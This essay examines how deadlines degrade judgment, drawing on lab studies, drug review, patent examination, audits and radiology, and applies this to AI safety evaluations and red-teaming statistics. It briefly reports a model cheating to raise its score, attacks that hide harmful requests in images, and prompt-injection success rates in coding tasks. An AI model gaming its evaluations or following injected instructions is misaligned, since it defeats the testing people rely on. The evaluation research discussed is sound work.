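People responded to deadlines by working faster, dropping some of the information, and switching to a simpler rule. With 25 seconds, they mostly worked faster and concentrated somewhat more on the most important details. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, similarly summarise the finding for moderate limits as people speeding up without changing how they processed the information. With only 15 seconds, people also changed their method, spending less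 effort on weighing each gamble as a whole and more on comparing all the gambles on a single feature, such as the chance of winning.

An evaluator whose time is cut from two weeks to one can read every transcript faster, but this risks careless mistakes. Reading only the failed runs saves more time but would miss a model that succeeded by cheating. Switching to a simpler rule may mean answering a different question, such as whether the new model scored higher than the last one instead of whether anyone could get it to do something dangerous.

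But a simpler rule is sometimes better. In computer simulations of decision rules, Payne and colleagues found that when time was very short, rules that began with the most important feature could beat a full weighing of the evidence that ran out of time halfway. Similarly, a small evaluation that testers finish may be more useful than half of a large one, provided they have chosen the right part to keep.

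There is also some evidence that mild pressure helps. Staal reports a meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues (1992) that separated two kinds of time pressure. Accuracy fell substantially when experimenters cut the time available. When they only told people at the start to work as fast as possible, people worked somewhat faster and slightly more accurately. People under too little pressure may also collect information they don't need. In an earlier simulation using the same submarine task, participants gathered too much information, even when the disadvantages clearly outweighed any possible benefit.

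Gonthier's students, by contrast, scored lower with a time limit that almost all of them could meet. This may be because the puzzles required sustained reasoning, while many of the tasks in the meta-analysis were simpler. If so, a moderate deadline would help more with the routine parts of an evaluation, such as setting up a familiar benchmark, than with working out what an unexpected score means. None of these experiments tested this on people doing both kinds of work.

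### Deciding before seeing all the options

People under stress may stop searching early even without a deadline. Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students multiple-choice analogy problems on a computer and recorded which answers they looked at before choosing. There was no time limit, but students threatened with an electric shock answered before looking at all the alternatives more often than the others, and they moved between alternatives in a less orderly way. Students who searched less thoroughly also tended to get more answers wrong.

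This is the clearest evidence that stress can cause premature closure even without time pressure. But the experiment used short problems with a fixed list of answers. An AI evaluator has to come up with the possible explanations as well as check them, and has no list showing how many remain.

Later findings are more mixed. Staal describes a study by Baradell and Klein (1993) in which people who had been through upsetting events looked at fewer alternatives, but mainly if they were unusually sensitive to sensations in their own bodies. Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994) found that people who searched quickly and haphazardly did better on their task than those who searched methodically, and that time pressure harmed only the methodical searchers. A thorough search is probably most useful when a wrong answer has serious consequences and the right one is hard to spot, which is usually the case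 when testers are trying to rule out a danger.

Time pressure can also lead people to give too much weight to whatever they learn first. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences* (Kruglanski and Freund, 1983) reported three experiments on this. In one, people read favourable information about a job candidate followed by unfavourable information, or the reverse, and their judgments depended more on what they had read first when they were under time pressure. In another, people graded an essay whose author's name suggested a particular ethnic background, and time pressure made their grades follow ethnic stereotypes more closely. In the third, people estimated a probability after starting from another number, and time pressure increased anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay near the starting number.

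Anchoring is well established. In 2014 the Many Labs project reproduced it in samples from dozens of laboratories, but it did not test whether time pressure makes anchoring stronger, so that claim has less support. Evaluators have plenty of anchors, since they usually know how the previous model scored and the developer may have told them what it expects them to find. If Kruglanski and Freund's result applies to them, a tester with three days will reach conclusions closer to those anchors than one with three weeks.

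### How the wording of a choice matters more in a hurry

People often choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is described as a gain or a loss. This is called a framing effect. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an eye-tracker to test whether time pressure makes the effect stronger. In a typical trial, a student received 60 yuan and chose between a sure outcome and a gamble with a 25% chance of keeping all of it. The screen described the sure outcome as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan", which leave the student with the same amount. Some trials had no time limit and others allowed one second.

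| | Gambled when the sure outcome was a gain | Gambled when it was a loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 36% | 49% | 13 points |
| One second | 11% | 85% | 74 points |

The 26 students in the analysis also looked less before choosing when they were rushed. Their eyes settled on the two options about ten times per trial without a time limit and five times with one. They looked more at the sure outcome than at the gamble when rushed, and more at the gamble when they had plenty of time.

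The size of this effect is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, a breakdown of the same untimed loss trials by screen position implies that the students gambled about 63% of the time, not 49%, which would make the untimed difference roughly 27 points. The researchers also told students to consider carefully and maximise their payoff when there was no time limit, but to respond as quickly as possible when there was one, so the instructions may have affected their choices as much as the limit itself. In a second experiment, with 24 students and a half-second gap between the two options appearing, time pressure had no statistically reliable effect on framing overall (*p* = 0.10).

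In the second experiment, the order of the options did matter more under time pressure. When the sure outcome was a loss and time was short, students gambled 71% of the time if the gamble appeared first and 53% if it appeared second. This fits Kruglanski and Freund's finding about first impressions, but Gong and colleagues had not predicted this particular pattern, and it too needs to be replicated.

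An executive deciding whether to release an AI model won't have to choose in one second, but may only skim a summary just before a meeting. The summary could describe the same results as "the tests found no dangerous capability" or "the tests could not rule out a dangerous capability", and an executive with no time to open the full report would have little besides the wording to go on.

The evidence is less clear on whether time pressure makes people more willing to take risks. Lin and Jia had 38 students choose between a small and a large stake, each with an even chance of winning or losing. The students chose the large stake more often with a one-second limit than with two or three seconds. But in a gambling study that Staal describes, people under time pressure chose lower risks and spent longer looking at the possible losses. Research on acute stress is also mixed. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled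 Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* summarises a meta-analysis in which stress had a significant effect only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. This research alone is not enough to predict that a rushed company would be more likely to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one.

### Experts who decide well at speed

The main objection to this argument is that experts often make good decisions very quickly without comparing options. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how commanders decide what to do at a fire and described the process as recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, which brings a suitable action to mind, and then imagines how that action would play out. The commander takes the action if it seems likely to work, and otherwise adjusts it or considers the next one. Keinan would have recorded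 this as choosing before seeing all the alternatives, but an expert's first option is usually a good one.

Studies of pilots support Klein up to a point. Wiggins and O'Hare (1995), whose work Staal describes, found that experienced pilots made weather decisions faster than novices and used more effective strategies, though they looked at fewer screens of information and went back to them less often. In another study, stress made novices' decisions worse but not experts'. Baddeley found that experience also reduced the narrowing of divers' attention in dangerous conditions, perhaps because experienced divers were less anxious.

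But people experienced in a job may not have experience with the decision at hand. Wiggins and O'Hare found that practice with weather decisions in particular best predicted how well pilots made them. In a simulation by Wickens and colleagues (1991), expert pilots made much the same decisions as novices but were more confident about them. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, another review for NASA, concludes that acute stress can impair the skilled performance of pilots and of experts in other fields, and notes that emergencies often require procedures that pilots rarely practise.

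Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was best known for research on the errors people make when they trust their intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's quick judgment can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn which cues matter. They also agreed that feeling confident doesn't prove that either condition holds. People who forecast distant political events meet both conditions poorly, but fire commanders meet them fairly well, because fires follow physical laws and a commander often sees within minutes whether a decision was wrong.

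AI evaluators meet these conditions for some judgments and not for others. A red-teamer who tries a new way around a safeguard sees the model's reply within seconds and can try hundreds more in a day. With such excellent feedback, experienced red-teamers have very likely developed a good sense of what to try next. The regularity is less certain, because developers can change their safeguards between models, or even between variants of a model.

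Experience with earlier models can help evaluators, but it can also mislead them. SecureBio's previous tests gave it good reason to expect refusals from the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, and it found otherwise by running the test. An evaluator used to taking scores at face value would have misjudged GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR caught the model's cheating by examining how it got its score. Quick judgments are safer for a minor update to a model the evaluator already knows.

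Evaluators get the poorest feedback on their most important judgment, whether a model is too weak to cause severe harm. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the evaluators may have been right, the safeguards may have held, or nobody capable may have tried to misuse it. If the company holds the model back, the evaluators may never learn whether they raised a false alarm. Even a tester as active as METR also has few cases to learn from.

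Anthropic's survey of its employees about Claude Opus 4.6 involved both kinds of judgment. People who use a model for work soon find out whether its code runs, so their impressions of how it handles familiar tasks may be quite accurate. But Anthropic asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and none of them had ever seen a model do that. Their experience was therefore a much better guide to what the model could do at the time than to how far it was from that threshold.

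## What deadlines do to drug reviewers, patent examiners, auditors and inspectors

Drug reviewers, patent examiners, auditors, food inspectors and radiologists resemble AI evaluators more closely than students solving timed puzzles do. They are trained people who have to pass, reject or report on something, often by a deadline, and who may wait years to learn whether they were right. Researchers have compared the decisions each group made with more time and with less. Such comparisons are harder to make in real workplaces than in a laboratory, because the cases that get less time may also be more difficult, or easier, than the rest.

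### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before 1992, FDA reviewers had no deadline. A law passed that year let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In exchange, the agency accepted targets of 12 months to review a standard drug (10 months since 1997) and six months to review a priority drug, meaning one for a condition that existing drugs treat badly or not at all. If it missed the target for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

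Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials found errors in the study's data. Carpenter admitted mistakes, replied that the FDA's records also had errors, and published corrected figures that supported the same conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported that, in the corrected figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying three of them would change the rate by more than three percentage points.

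The follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011), used more years of data and more detailed controls. It first showed that the deadlines had clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the approval rate in the sixth month had been low.

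A study of 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio, near-deadline against other drugs |
|---|---|
| New black-box warning (the FDA's most serious label warning) | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| Company stopped selling one form of the drug | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

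An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance it doesn't. The paper describes these ratios as multiples of probability, which slightly overstates the difference between the groups. For example, if 5% of other drugs received a new black-box warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean about 15% of near-deadline drugs did.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the label's wording and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Within the deadline era, the near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely to get a committee review, but that difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

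The comparison group is the weak point, because drugs approved "at other times" probably include some that were simple enough to finish early and others that overran because reviewers insisted on more evidence. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience, but not for how worrying reviewers found the file.

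In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said that the follow-up also contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables. In their cleaned version, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter had a stake in the answer, as did Lanthier and Nardinelli, who were among the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 paper.

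Two other papers with FDA co-authors are weaker evidence against the deadline effect than they seem. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. But the same law paid for extra reviewers, which may have offset any harm from deadlines, and an average over all drugs could hide a problem confined to those approved just before their deadlines. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), concluded that reviewers could not have predicted most later safety problems from the data they had. But it examined information that is easy to quantify, and a careful reviewer considers more than that when reading a drug application.

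A separate group's analysis supports Carpenter, though the effect was smaller. Near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of other drugs. Fast review evidently isn't dangerous in itself, perhaps because the clearest cases get the fastest reviews. If deadlines do have an effect, it is on drugs that reviewers would otherwise have kept working on.

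### The December rush

A better test would use a deadline unrelated to the drug. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) used calendar dates in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. They know of no regulator that has to meet an approval quota by the end of December, yet December accounts for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those in the European Union, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea combined, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rise in the last days of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and before Lunar New Year in Asia only. The most natural explanation is that people want to finish pending work before a break.

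Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than others approved for the same disease in the same year. This difference was clearly significant in Europe and narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level in the United States. When December's share of a year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, reports per December drug rose by about another 10%, which fits the idea that reviewers examine each application more hastily when they have more of them to finish.

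Cohen and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. Drugs approved in December were no more chemically novel than others, and the excess in adverse reports remained after the researchers accounted for how widely American patients used each drug. Companies also didn't seem to be timing risky applications to land in December, since drugs whose official deadline fell in that month had no more adverse reports than others. The excess was therefore associated with the actual rush to approve drugs.

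This is stronger evidence than Carpenter's, but reviewers may still choose which files to finish before the holidays, and reported adverse effects are suspicions that are often unconfirmed. The paper's estimate that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year deserves little weight, because it assumes that the drug caused every excess reported death. Cohen and colleagues also point out that if regulators are normally too strict, laxer reviews in December could benefit patients on balance.

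### Patent examiners who get less time after a promotion

US patent examiners get a set number of hours for each application, and each promotion cuts those hours by 10 to 15%. An examiner at the top of the scale gets about half as long as one at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners through successive promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

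According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), patent examiners at grade 14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at grade 7, in data covering 1.4 million applications. The article also cites Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

A higher grant rate could also mean that senior examiners are better at recognising good inventions. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had already shown that more experienced examiners grant more patents, as the blog Written Description noted in 2014. Following individual examiners helps separate the effect of experience from that of time pressure, because experience builds up gradually while the hours allowed per application fall on the day of a promotion. But a promotion can also bring lighter supervision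 on that same day, which could explain a rise in grants too.

Frakes and Wasserman also looked at whether the extra patents were mistakes. Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, reports that these patents fared worse when challenged later in the US and when compared with parallel applications at foreign patent offices. Applications that hurried examiners rejected were no more likely to be appealed than other rejections. Haste therefore seems to have increased wrong approvals but not wrong rejections, although an applicant may drop a good application because an appeal costs too much.

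Patent law helps explain why rushed examiners err toward granting patents. An examiner must presume that an application is valid and grant it unless they can find and explain a reason not to. The usual reason is prior art, an earlier publication or product showing that the invention isn't new. An examiner who runs out of time before finding any has no grounds for refusal and has to grant the patent.

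### Food inspectors at the end of a shift

Food inspectors face a milder version of the same pressure, and their records show a smaller effect. Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. According to The Counter's article on the study, *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants as the day goes on*, inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, which would come to about 12% fewer by the fifth. They cited 5.1% fewer when a visit threatened to run past the end of the shift.

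The decline over the day looks more like fatigue than time pressure, since nobody shortened the later visits. The end of a shift is closer to a deadline, though a tired inspector who wants to go home is affected by both fatigue and time pressure. Nobody knows the true number of violations in each kitchen, so Ibanez and Toffel could only compare what inspectors wrote down. Still, inspectors more probably overlooked violations late in the day than invented them in the morning.

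They also found that an inspector who had just seen a badly run kitchen cited more violations at the next one. An evaluator who has just tested a model that cheated constantly may likewise be harsher on the next model, or at least more alert. Time pressure doesn't cause this effect, but a packed schedule gives it more chances to occur.

### Auditors after the filing date moved

An auditor checks a company's accounts before the company files them, usually by a legal deadline. In *Audit Time Pressure and Earnings Quality*, Lambert and colleagues (2017) studied what happened when the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave larger listed companies, known as accelerated filers, fewer days to file their annual reports. They measured earnings quality, roughly how faithfully a company's stated profits reflect its business, and treated a fall in it as a sign of a weaker audit.

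Earnings quality fell at companies where the auditor finished in fewer days than before, but not visibly at those where the audit had already been fast enough to meet the new deadline. The drop was larger at the smaller accelerated filers, and larger in the first round of deadline changes than in the second. Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said that time pressure made it hard to obtain and assess complex valuations. Gonthier's students did worse even under a generous time limit, but an auditor who has done the same audit for years knows how long it takes and may have no reason to hurry.

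Regulations in 2003 and 2004 shortened filing periods but also added work for both companies and auditors, as *Unexpected Consequences*, a study of smaller firms not subject to the new deadlines, points out. A drop in quality could therefore come from the extra work as much as from the lost days, which makes it harder to tell how much an extra week would help.

Smaller firms also waited longer for their audits when their auditors had many clients under the new deadlines, because the auditors moved staff to the urgent work. Audit offices with more spare capacity coped better. AI testers face the same problem when a second model is waiting to be tested.

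Accounting researchers distinguish time pressure caused by too few paid hours from time pressure caused by a fixed deadline. In a review of the field, Pietsch and Messier (2017) cite an argument that deadlines may be the greater threat to audit quality. A public commitment can also affect judgment, separately from the deadline itself. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections if the client had already announced its earnings. The effect disappeared when the client's audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, was actively involved and kept in touch with the auditors.

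### Radiologists reading at double speed

Radiology is the only field in which researchers have told professionals to work faster and counted their mistakes. In a pilot study, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) collected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of complexity. According to Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting Speeds* (2015), each of five radiologists read a randomly assigned set of 12 scans at normal speed and a separate set of 12 at about twice that speed.

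The five made major misses in 6 of 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at the faster speed (*p* = 0.032).

That calculation treats the 120 readings as independent, but they came from only five radiologists. Four of the five did worse when hurried, and five coin tosses would produce at least four heads about 19% of the time. Each radiologist also read different scans at the two speeds. Random assignment was the only safeguard against one set being harder than the other, and it is a weak one with 12 scans per set. In a 2015 interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya asked for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an ordinary day's work.

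The rest of the evidence is mixed. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* cites Muroff and Berlin's criticism that such research often relies on a few radiologists reading a few images. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which reports with a discrepancy had taken about as long as reports without one, 25.8 minutes against 25.0 for CT scans and 1.2 against 1.0 for X-rays. The samples were small (27 CT scans and 30 X-rays), and the method could easily hide some of the harm from rushing, because hard scans take longer and also cause more errors.

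In a collection of 254 errors by neuroradiologists, faster reading was associated more with errors of perception, in which the doctor never noticed the abnormality, than with errors of interpretation. When Edwards and colleagues had 14 radiologists read batches of images at three speeds, the radiologists made fewer false positives under time pressure. Nearly all of them could finish in half their usual time, but said they could not have kept up that pace.

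### Which errors increase, and by how much

| People | What reduced or strained their time | Result | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug reviewers (Carpenter and colleagues) | Legal review deadline | Odds of later safety action 3 to 7 times higher; disputed | Harder drugs reach the deadline |
| Drug reviewers (Cohen and colleagues) | Year-end | About 20% more adverse reports | Reviewers choose what to finish |
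| Patent examiners (Frakes and Wasserman) | Promotion | Grant rate 29% higher at grade 14 than at grade 7 | Experience, lighter supervision |
| Food inspectors (Ibanez and Toffel) | Later visits, end of shift | 3 to 5% fewer violations cited | Fatigue |
| Auditors (Lambert and colleagues) | Earlier filing date | Lower earnings quality | New audit work at the same time |
| Radiologists (Sokolovskaya and colleagues) | Instruction to read faster | Major misses 27% against 10% | Chance, different scans |

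The radiology experiment has the cleanest design but far too few participants. The patent study is probably the best, because it follows the same examiners through a change in their hours and covers an enormous number of decisions. Carpenter's comparison is the weakest at separating the effects of time and difficulty, which is unfortunate because a drug reviewer's job most resembles an AI evaluator's.

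The results measure different things and can't be averaged, but the largest effects look suspicious. They come from the study with five radiologists and from the disputed drug data, and small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate an effect. The two studies with thousands of decisions on routine work found shifts of a few per cent among inspectors and a moderate change among examiners after a large cut in hours. A reasonable guess is that trained people's judgment suffers modestly when their time is cut a little, and can suffer a good deal more when it is halved.

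Most of these researchers could detect missed problems but not false alarms. Both teams studying drugs looked only at approved ones, and withdrawals can't reveal good drugs that were wrongly rejected. Carpenter and colleagues note that rejecting a drug just before the deadline can send the work back to the company, so hurried reviewers may well turn down good drugs too. False alarms did not increase in the two settings where researchers could check for them. Rejected patent applicants appealed no more often, and Edwards's radiologists raised fewer false positives.

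One explanation for most of this is that people who run short of time tend to give the answer that takes the least work to justify. For a patent examiner, that means granting the patent; for a food inspector, listing fewer violations; and for a radiologist, reporting nothing abnormal. Drug reviewers have other reasons to lean towards approval. Cohen and colleagues point out that approvals look like output, that companies and patients protest against rejections immediately, and that the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

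### How far this carries over to AI evaluators

If people default to the easiest answer when time runs out, the rules of an evaluation matter as much as its length. A tester who must demonstrate a dangerous capability before anyone will delay a launch is in the same position as a patent examiner, and the model passes if the search is unfinished. Requiring staff to rule the danger out reverses that default, so haste should produce more false alarms. In practice the reversal is only partial, because a company can fall back on its staff's judgment when the tests are inconclusive, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

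AI evaluators also lack a settled standard of correctness. Someone can check a radiologist's report against the scan, and a court or a foreign patent office can review a patent. No later result can confirm an evaluator's report that a model cannot help build a weapon, although better ways of eliciting the model's capabilities may show that the report was wrong.

The public record of AI evaluation windows is too small and varied for any statistical method to isolate an effect of time. It has about 15 entries, for different testers doing different work on models that differ far more than two heart drugs do. Carpenter had data on 337 drugs over 14 years, and the two sides still couldn't agree on whether deadlines had an effect.

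Feedback comes late or never. Among new drugs that ran into safety problems, the first problem appeared a median of 4.2 years after approval. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about three months after Opus 4.5. By the time anyone had four years of experience with a model, its evaluators would have tested a dozen successors with different methods, and what they learned from the older model might no longer apply. Drug regulators keep databases of adverse reactions, but AI testers have nothing on that scale for linking a later incident to an evaluation that should have caught it.

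Other differences favour the AI evaluator. A drug reviewer can change a drug's label but not its molecule, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards within days of SecureBio's warning. Several teams often test the same model, so another team may catch what one misses, unless they all run out of time in the same week.

No published experiment appears to have given AI evaluators different amounts of time and compared what they found. The evidence that deadlines harm their work consists of testers' complaints, a few admissions by companies and the parallels above. To run such an experiment, researchers could train a model to hide a particular ability, give it to several teams for three days and several others for three weeks, and count how many teams found the ability and how many reported dangers that weren't there. Knowing the right answer, the researchers could measure both kinds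 of error, which nobody studying approved drugs can do. The obstacle is finding enough skilled teams who can spare three weeks.

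## Red-teaming in a short window

A red team that runs out of time may find nothing wrong only because it stopped looking. A clean report is stronger evidence of safety when the team has tried many varied attacks, and a short window tends to reduce both the number and the variety.

### How a red team spends its time

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to first learn what the system can do and where people will use it, then work backwards from the possible harms to the attacks. This saves effort later. For example, a small model may not understand instructions written in an unusual encoding, so there is little point in hiding a harmful request that way.

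The developer decides which version of the model the testers get. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what the model can do, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. A version with all its safeguards is closer to what the public will use, but it exists only near the end of development.

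Testers can then try known attacks, which is quick because the attacks are already written. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing before releasing it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Inventing new attacks takes longer and may not uncover a weakness. Microsoft's testers tried a variety of techniques on a model that accepts both text and images before finding its main weakness. The model usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared inside a picture.

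When an attack works, testers have to find out how often it works, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a test for gender stereotypes, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Testers also rate how serious a failure is. OpenAI usually asks them to record a risk level and how they chose it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that these ratings take more expertise as models improve.

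Finally, the developer changes the model or its safeguards, and the testers attack it again. Microsoft did several rounds of this with its Phi-3 models. One round is often too few, since a fix can introduce a new weakness.

### What a short window removes first

No published study appears to have recorded how red teams divide their time when a deadline changes, but some tasks take about as long in a short window as in a long one. Suppose a team needs two days to learn the system, one to run known attacks and one to write the report. Cutting the window from ten days to five would then reduce the time for everything else, including inventing new attacks, from six days to one.

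Retesting is vulnerable for another reason: it comes last and depends on the developer finishing a fix in time. UK AISI could not check the final configuration of GPT-5.5, but SecureBio could retest GPT-6.2 Astra because it had found the missing refusals early.

Time pressure may also push testers towards attacks they already know. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people choose repeatedly among four options with unknown payoffs. In some rounds people had unlimited time, and in others they had 400 milliseconds per choice. Under the time limit, they repeated their previous choice more often, chose uncertain options less often and earned slightly less. A red-teamer faces a similar choice between an attack that has worked before and an untried one, but has hours to make it. The experiment suggests how time pressure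 might lead testers to reuse familiar attacks, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs when they have hours to decide.

Software testing is a closer comparison. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of an experiment in which students designed software tests with those of three replications. The students mostly wrote tests to check that a program did what its specification described, and few for situations the specification left out. Time pressure made this imbalance worse in the pooled results, although the original experiment, with 42 students, had found no such effect. The equivalent in red-teaming would be to check that a model refuses every request on a list, and to spend little time looking for harmful requests that are not on it.

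A developer can partly make up for a short window by adding red-teamers. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which hurried testers found fewer defects each but more per hour. In *More Testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen concluded that several hurried testers together found more defects than one unhurried tester. They cautioned that the right number of testers depends on how many reports are duplicates or invalid. Adding red-teamers helps little if they all try the same popular jailbreaks.

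### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding each time a tester tries it, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that the attack fails every time in *n* attempts is:

Chance of missing the failure = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who makes 300 attempts has a 74% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5%.

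A tester can use the same formula to interpret a clean result. Setting the chance of missing the failure to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean attempts | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
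|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 97% | 99.7% | About 10% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 0 | 5% | 74% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5% | 0.01% |

A short window therefore makes it much harder to find rare failures than common ones. The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra were so common that a handful of attempts would have exposed them. But a safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts will probably look perfect after a week of manual testing, and would fail about 100 times in a million such attempts by users.

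*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a small test to forecast harmful behaviour over many more queries. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond with a particular harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can project the trend forward. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This could save a rushed team a great deal of time, but the forecasts are presumably less accurate the more the test queries differ from what users will ask.

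### Why similar attempts count for less

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but red-teamers' attempts rarely are. Suppose a team makes 3,000 attempts by rewording each of 30 ideas 100 times. If the wording makes no difference, all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, and the team has effectively made only 30 attempts. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Usually the wording makes some difference. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they use this correction:

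Effective number of attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each idea, and *r* is how strongly those versions' results correlate, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Even if *r* is 0.1, the 3,000 attempts are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.1%. The correction is rough for very rare failures, and a team that finds no failures can't measure *r*, because all its results are the same.

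Test results for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, show how far an estimate based on the single-attempt success rate can be from the measured result. An automated attacker tried to make the model follow malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading during coding tasks. With the model reasoning before it answered and its safeguards switched on, a single attempt succeeded 2.09% of the time. If attempts were independent and succeeded at that rate, 200 of them would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 test scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 15, even though it could refine its attack as it went. Independent attempts would have reached 15 after about 22 tries.

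The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. A tester who happened to choose one of the other 25 scenarios would have seen all 200 attacks fail and calculated an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate, which is below the average across all 40 scenarios.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. Thousands of typed requests to Microsoft's image-reading model would have shown very little about how it would respond to requests hidden in pictures.

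### How "nothing found" becomes "nothing there"

Hurried testers may not realise how much they have missed. In *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, Salman and Turhan (2018) gave 87 graduate students 30 or 60 minutes to design tests for a music app. Out of a list of 68 possible tests, students with 30 minutes covered about 12% on average, and those with 60 minutes about 14%. Their average ratings of their own performance were 43 and 45 out of 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

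The loss of coverage was modest given that one group had half the time. A red team should worry more that even the unhurried students missed about 86% of the list, and that students who covered more tended to rate themselves slightly lower.

In other experiments, including Gonthier's, people did notice the effects of time pressure. The medical searchers in the study by van der Vegt and colleagues were 46% more confident in their answers under the loosest time limit than under the tightest. But the participants in both experiments were answering questions and could feel unsure of their answers, while a tester can't feel unsure about an attack they never thought of.

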